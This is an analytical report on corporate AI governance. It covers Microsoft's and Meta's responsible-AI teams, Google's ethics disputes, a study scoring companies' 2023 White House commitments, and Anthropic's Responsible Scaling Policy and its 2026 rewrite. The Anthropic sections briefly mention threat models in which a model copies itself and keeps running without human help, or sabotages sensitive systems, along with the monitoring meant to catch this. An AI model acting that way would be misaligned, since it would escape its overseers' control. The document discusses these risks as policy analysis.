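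The Office of Responsible AI survived, but its job was to write rules. The ethics and society team had helped designers and engineers apply them. Gizmodo relayed a former team member's recollection that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which first reported the layoffs, cites current and former employees who said Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to tie its principles to product design.

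Microsoft answered that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in its Office of Responsible AI and across its product teams. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) summarised the argument as being that the product teams now had their own people to put the principles into practice. Later figures support the claim about numbers, as the company's responsible-AI community grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023. It is harder to tell from a headcount whether any of them took over the work of the seven.

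In a recording that Platformer obtained, a corporate vice president told the team after the October reorganisation that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Scott also co-chaired the council that oversees responsible AI, so he was accountable for releasing the models both quickly and cautiously.

### Finding out what a customer does

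A review before a sale also relies on what the customer says it will do with the product. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns on the issue, puts the number of calls in the millions.

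Microsoft said in May that it had investigated its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. It opened another review after the Guardian's article. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and had applied this rule around the world for more than two decades.

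He also thanked the Guardian. In a passage quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*, he explained that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get because the company had promised its customers privacy. That promise is reasonable, since few hospitals or banks would use a cloud provider that read their files, but it leaves Microsoft dependent on journalists and their sources to learn of a serious breach. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months against its work for the Israeli military, and the company had fired five of them in connection with the protests.

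Unlike most promises in this field, Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance had a consequence for a customer that broke it, though the effect on the surveillance may have been small. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the IDF unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. GeekWire reported that Microsoft would continue to supply Israel with cybersecurity services.

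### Google's council and its ethics researchers

In March 2019, Google named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help it apply its AI Principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Some critics also objected to another member, the head of a drone company. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company said that the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

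There is a case for including conservatives on a council that advises Google on technology for everyone. The dispute over the council's members drew attention away from how little power it had. It could only advise, and Google had planned four meetings that year.

Google's own ethics researchers had more time and knew the company better. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team that studied the social effects of AI. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, including their energy use and the biases they learn from text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective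 immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had come in too late for a proper review and had ignored work on making such models more efficient and less biased. Research papers are often criticised for gaps like these, and the usual remedy is revision. An academic conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. More than 2,500 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Sundar Pichai apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff about their place at the company.

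Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had been searching her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and Google accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. An employer can reasonably enforce rules against that, but the team had now lost both its leaders in under three months, after a dispute that began with research critical of a technology Google was developing. Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its responsible-AI research and announced in May that it would double the staff to 200. The expansion did not resolve Gebru's question about who at Google could stop a critical paper and on what grounds.

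### Meta's break-up of its team

From 2019, Meta had a responsible-AI team whose work included checking its models' training data for bias. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the team. Most members were to join the group building generative AI products, and others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible development, and that the staff would keep supporting that work across the company.

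A practical argument for the move is that specialists who sit with engineers can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. But they also report to the managers responsible for launching the product. The old team had not been powerful either. According to Business Insider, layoffs and a reorganisation earlier that year had left it much smaller, with little independence, and its proposals had to go through long negotiations before anyone acted on them.

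### The Partnership on AI

In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in which companies, academics and campaign groups work out good practices together. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly, and that it saw a shrinking role for groups like itself. By then Access Now supported a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and companies that sold the technology were unlikely to agree to one.

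The Partnership had no power to punish its members, so Access Now was judging it by whether discussion alone had changed them. Its record on that measure is mixed. In 2019 it published a report critical of the software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its 2023 guidelines on AI-generated media won the support of OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok and the BBC, among others. Both documents are useful, but a company can leave the Partnership or ignore its advice with few consequences.

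### What gives a team power

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies make responsible for ethics. These employees had to fit their work to three beliefs common in the industry: that talented people can be trusted to decide well, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. An ethics owner who wants a bias-testing tool can appeal to the belief in technical solutions, but one who thinks the company should not sell a profitable product has to argue against the belief that the market sets the limits.

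Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that much responsible-AI work was reactive, often prompted by bad publicity, and that companies' performance measures seldom rewarded it. The Guardian's part in the Israeli case suggests publicity still mattered four years later.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali and colleagues, 2023) examines the experiences of technology workers who were trying to build ethics into products. The workers struggled to get attention in organisations focused on product launches, and to show results in companies that rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising concerns carried considerable personal risk, especially for workers from marginalised groups. Studies like these rely on people who chose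 to talk, so they cannot show how common each problem is, but the events at Microsoft, Google and Meta closely fit the workers' accounts.

A responsible-AI team's authority over launches matters most. A team that can only advise must persuade a product manager who has a deadline, whereas Microsoft's reviewers can set conditions for a launch. In a filing published in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft also promises to pause the development and deployment of an advanced model if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. But Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, and reviewers would have more power with a threshold that the product team could not adjust.

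The reporting line determines who hears an objection after a product manager rejects it. Microsoft's programme reaches the board, and its council now meets quarterly, so reviewers can take an objection past a single reluctant manager. This helps less when the pressure to launch comes from the company's leadership, as it did in 2022.

Funding determines how closely companies can review their AI products. Microsoft's experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, the latter being about ten every working day. Employees now answer a short set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. This is a sensible way to focus limited attention on the riskiest products if the answers are right, and Microsoft has added quality checks on them.

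The last protection is against dismissal. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, but it can change that policy. European data protection law goes further by prohibiting a company from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for doing the job, and by requiring that the officer report directly to the highest level of management. Similar protection would not have saved Microsoft's ethics and society team or Meta's responsible-AI team, because a company can abolish a team without punishing anyone in it. The European rules address this by requiring many organisations to have a data protection officer.

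## The 2023 White House commitments, scored company by company

Internal reviews like Microsoft's are hard to compare across companies, because each company writes its own rules and decides what to publish about them. The promises that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 allow a better comparison. All the signatories accepted nearly the same text, and Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked each company's public record against it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

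### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. In its September announcement, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order on AI. President Trump later rescinded that order, but the voluntary commitments remained in place.

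The table summarises the eight commitments, with the average score that Wang and colleagues calculated for each.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To test models themselves and with independent experts | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | To tell other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
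| 3. Security of model weights | To limit access to unreleased weights and guard against theft by insiders | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Reports from outsiders | To offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking | To mark AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | To publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models | 64% |
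| 7. Research on societal risks | To study harms such as bias, and to protect privacy and children | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | To support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and to educate the public about AI | 35% |

Parts of the White House text are detailed. Red-teaming had to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical equipment; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. The watermarking commitment exempts material that nobody would mistake for reality and the default voices of AI assistants. But none of the eight commitments specifies how much effort is enough. A company could report that it had done external red-teaming whether it hired one outside expert for an afternoon or fifty for a month.

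In July, the passages about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, a limit that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days. For the second round, in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Without the change, those passages might never have applied to companies behind the frontier. For example, a new Cohere model that beat its previous one but was weaker than GPT-4 would have been covered only under the September wording.

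### How the researchers scored them

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Red-teaming became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. Public reporting became seven. A company scored one on an indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence that it had fulfilled that part of the commitment, and zero otherwise. The 16 companies received 480 scores in total.

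The researchers collected blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and similar documents published up to 31 December 2024. They also ran a search for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and read the pages it found. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses out of fairness, so that each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish.

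Two of the paper's four authors scored every item independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest in discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. Just over half of the final scores were points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was about halfway between that level and 100%. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the commitments.

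The scoring was strict in some places and generous in others. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI still scored zero for helping citizens understand AI because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct undermined the same goal.

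### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with four. The table below also shows which companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier model developers, at the end of 2024.

| Company | Signed | Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
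| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 37% or 47% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 37% or 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
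| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

Palantir and Scale AI each have two scores because the paper's text and its detailed score sheet give different figures for them. The overall average also varies slightly, from 52% on the journal's abstract page to 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in the paper's body. The score sheet gives an average of 53.3%, while the company scores listed in the text give 52.5%.

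Companies did best on the commitments that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. All 16 had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, an information-sharing body set up by a government agency. Far fewer met the commitments that cost more or exposed them to scrutiny. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming covered every listed risk.

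Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To earn it, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Microsoft missed the point despite its large responsible-AI programme.

Apple's score needs some allowance for time because it signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off date, while every other company had more than 15 months to act and publish.

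### Points for models that companies do not make

The 92% average for watermarking is the highest of any commitment, but it is misleading. The 16 companies were scored on four indicators each and received 59 of 64 possible points. Eight of them had no models that generated images or audio, and the researchers gave each of these companies all four points by default, which accounts for 32 of the 59.

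The other eight companies, which did make images and audio, earned 27 of their 32 points, or 84%, still a better average than for any other commitment. Six of them sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which runs an industry standard for recording where content came from. Stability AI missed one point and Apple missed all four. The default points distort comparisons between companies. For example, Salesforce scored four points more than Apple on this commitment because its main models produced only text.

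A default also explains why the paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The 16 companies were scored on three indicators, for a total of 48 possible points. According to the text, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 67%, or two points out of three. The score sheet gives Amazon and Google one point each. The text lists the remaining 11 companies, including Palantir, at zero. The total is eight points out of 48, or 16.7%, which rounds to 17%.

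The higher figure, 22.9%, requires 11 points, three more than the 17% figure. The extra three come from the paper's appendix, which gives Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The same three points explain why Palantir has two overall scores, 11 and 14 out of 30. Only 17% fits the company scores listed in the text, which also says that no company received full marks. The published version still has both figures, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. Leaving Palantir out might be fairest, since it had no frontier model's weights to protect, and would make the average 8 out of 45, or 18%. Weight security has the lowest average whichever figure is used.

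The defaults have less effect on the average across all companies, which falls from about 53% to about 50% without these 35 points and the indicators they belong to.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they signed the commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit association that works on the safe development of frontier models. It lets members share information about risks and publishes technical reports, partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments such as those made in Seoul.

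The Forum's six members took the top six places, with an average of 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Forum membership was enough to earn the points for two of the 30 indicators, which cover sharing information with other companies and belonging to a forum that exchanges information on risks. Leaving out those two indicators narrows the gap by only about three percentage points. Eight companies received watermarking points by default, and seven of them were outside the Forum, so leaving out the default points widens the gap from 34 percentage points to 40.

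Wealth may help, since a large company can employ more people to write safety documents, but it can't be the whole explanation. Nvidia and Apple, two of the richest companies in the world, scored 50% and 13%. The commitments read like a list of duties for a company that trains its own frontier models and offers them to the public. They probably suited Forum members better, because several of the other signatories did little of either.

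Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories did better. The July 2023 group averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. This nearly repeats the finding about Forum members, because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored only 37%.

### What the scores cannot show

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that they found a company had broken its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done. The exceptions were the commitment to public reporting and a clause under red-teaming in which companies promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. Salesforce, for example, provides services that detect insider threats, but it earned no point because it did not make clear whether it uses them to protect its own AI systems. It may use them for this,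 and it had not promised to tell the public whether it does.

Companies sometimes have good reasons for disclosing little. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help somebody steal them, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government in confidence. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that each point for weight security had been earned by at least one company, so others could presumably disclose more without endangering themselves. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats without describing how it worked.

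The public reporting scores are better evidence of broken promises, because a company that published nothing had not done what it promised. Only five of the 16 companies earned the point for publishing safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia did publish safety results, but it did not earn the point because none of them covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and the July wording may not have covered the flagship of a smaller company such as Inflection.

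The study cannot measure how much the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that refused to sign. The researchers asked Perplexity for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began in the spring could earn a point for a promise made in the summer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored well because their business practices already fitted the commitments, in which case the companies had partly promised to continue what they were already doing.

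The Frontier Model Forum is one of the more likely examples of the commitments having a real effect. The second commitment required companies to establish or join a body for sharing safety information, and four signatories founded the Forum that same month, though they may have planned to do so anyway.

Journalists examined the commitments before the researchers did. For the first anniversary in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found more red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. Her article, as excerpted in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, credits the industry with "some welcome progress,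 with big caveats". Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also published for the anniversary, called adherence "patchy". Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan whom Heikkilä interviewed, was harsher. According to *Hickok* (Hindi, 2024), she thought companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI and that the United States needed regulation.

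Heikkilä and Wang and colleagues largely agree, which is reassuring because Heikkilä relied on what companies told the magazine, while Wang and colleagues used what companies had published. Heikkilä's more favorable view of red-teaming is mostly due to which companies were covered. The average red-teaming score is 35% across all 16 signatories but 67% for the six that answered the magazine.

On information sharing, the same six companies average 83% in the study, while Heikkilä saw little progress. The study gives points for joining organisations, which outsiders can see, but it is much harder to find out whether the members then tell each other anything useful.

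### Transparency since the study

The scores stop at the end of 2024, and no later study has repeated them for all 16 companies. The nearest thing to an update is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, came out in December 2025. It is only partly independent of the White House study, because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both. Klyman also took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the index's scores.

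The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release terms, and 36 concern its use, such as who the customers are and how the company handles misuse. The team asks companies to submit a report on their practices, scores it, and discusses the results with them. It contacted 23 companies for this edition and scored 13. Six of the 13 had not prepared a report, so the team collected their public information with help from an AI agent, whose findings it checked by hand.

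The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and OpenAI lost 14 points.

These averages exaggerate the swings, because the method changed each time. In 2024 the team began to accept reports from the companies, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company and account for much of the rise. In 2025 it rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, giving DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies averaged 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the drop from 58.

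Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that a harder set of indicators cannot explain. Companies also became less willing to take part, though the harder indicators may have discouraged some of them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The number of reports fell from 14 to seven, and Anthropic and Mistral were among the companies that stopped preparing their own.

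The five Forum members in the index, which does not score Microsoft, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. IBM finished far ahead of them, despite scoring only 53% on the White House commitments. The two exercises measure different things, as the commitments did not require companies to disclose their training data or energy use. Where the two overlap, the index shows that companies tend to report tests of their models' abilities and risks, as the sixth commitment requires, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions can look more capable than it is.

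### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state precisely their goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A phrase like "protecting children" does not do this. Governments could put these details in an appendix and keep the main text short enough for the public to read. Companies might refuse to sign a more precise and demanding text, or might do only what it required. But more precise commitments would have spared the researchers from deciding for themselves what counted as red-teaming.

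They also recommend fitting commitments to the companies that sign them. The promise about frontier model weights barely applied to Palantir, and Anthropic had no images to watermark. The 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent did this better by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the platforms they run.

Finally, Wang and colleagues recommend that the public be able to check the results. Each company could publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each commitment. Several signatories have published accounts of their progress, but the researchers sometimes disagreed with them. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, although it had not specified that its reward programme covered its AI systems. The researchers prefer a page on Anthropic's website that lists the company's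 commitments and matches each one to particular actions. They hope such reports would also clarify whether companies had changed their behaviour, which would require each company to state which actions it was already taking before it signed.

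## Anthropic's safety policy and its refusal of Pentagon terms

In September 2023, two months after signing the White House commitments, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a more demanding set of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first frontier safety framework published by any company. The policy listed abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Around the same time, it refused to remove two limits on the US military's use of Claude, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

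### Thresholds, safeguards and a promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) borrowed the policy's structure from the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

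Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would secure the weights so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Dangerous abilities can emerge partway through training, so the timing of the tests mattered. Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It also designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at about 100. A model that passed the tests at 99 units would be tested again at 396, well short of 600.

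If the tests gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had put them in place or shown that the tests were too cautious. The policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

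Anthropic itself would run the tests, judge the results and decide on any pause. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in the company's governance.

### A wider exception for rivals

A company that pauses alone may fall behind, and the 2023 policy addressed this in two places. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic said that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not accept a catastrophic risk from its own models just because other companies' models posed one too.

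In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the second version of the policy, in October 2024, broadened the exception. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the wording. The exception applied if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add only a little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

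In 2023, Anthropic's safety policy gave a rogue state about to cause disaster as its example of an emergency that could justify an exception to the promise to pause. From 2024, a careless competitor could be enough, so Anthropic could justify an exception by comparing itself with rivals, which it had once ruled out. The new exception was in a footnote, and many people still believed the promise was binding.

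Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy as its models approached ASL-3. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped its general rule of preparing tests one level ahead, though it did describe some further thresholds. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public version.

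That may be right, but the standard came into use the same month. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet just as the company's own progress required it to comply.

### What the policy delivered

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. It now runs classifiers, programs that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers.

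These safeguards are the best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's conduct. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without a very similar policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. Karnofsky has an interest in the policy's reputation, but he also admits he has doubts about whether the result was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention away from routine security work.

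In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy with influencing other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. That example was not the only influence, because the Seoul commitments of 2024 required signatories to publish a framework.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it acknowledges that this did not work. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call the risk low, but the results did not prove that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

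The company has also reported some of its own lapses. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Publishing these lapses exposed the company to criticism, but Anthropic itself decided how serious they were and what to do about them.

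### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and contains no general promise to pause. For each dangerous ability, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone.

| Ability of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
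|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend the same safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security against state hackers |
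| Sabotage by an AI with wide access to sensitive systems | Publish what the models can do, how Anthropic monitors them and how large the risk is | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Doubling the pace of AI progress | Research on stronger security, full records of critical development work, and assessments of the models' behaviour | A strong argument that neither states nor the company's own staff could misuse the model, and that it has no dangerous goals |

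The safeguards from 2025 remain in force, but Anthropic dropped its commitment to stronger ones for future models, most importantly security good enough to keep state hackers from stealing the weights. Version 2.2 of the policy required this for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, but version 3.0 only recommends it.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. It does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation it expects.

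Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, such as finding unconventional ways to protect model weights and having AI search the company's development records for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic will grade its progress in public but says the goals are "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and some used only by its staff, and explains whether the benefits justify the danger. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

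Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that could double the pace of progress and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust decide whether that is the case. The reviewers see a nearly complete copy, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their criticisms. In February Anthropic said none of its models yet required such a review, though it was already running trials. It also kept an earlier promise to have outsiders check each year whether it follows its own procedures.

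### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that everyone might be safer if all developers held back, but that a company holding back alone would fall behind. The least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely.

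Version 2.2 already partly solved this problem, because it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a careless rival had passed a threshold or was about to. The rewrite matters most when Anthropic reaches a threshold first. In that case, the old policy required Anthropic to stop unless a dangerous rival was close behind, while the new one lets it continue unless it has clear evidence that no rival is close. When rivals' progress is uncertain, as it usually is, the default is now to continue rather than stop.

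Karnofsky's stronger argument is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state hackers by then without a pause that might last for years. The staff who assessed the models therefore had a strong reason to conclude that the models had not crossed those thresholds.

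Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, which was one of its thresholds, but admitted that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to slow down. He expects that, without clear evidence of danger, others would have seen it as a false alarm.

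Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise openly, and they prefer the last. They had never thought a pause likely, but they think releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have hurt Anthropic's reputation more under the old promise. They expect less alarm over a report that admits to an unacceptable risk while defending the release. They would have liked more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for the goals in the Roadmap, and they worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat from its promise without adopting the new reports.

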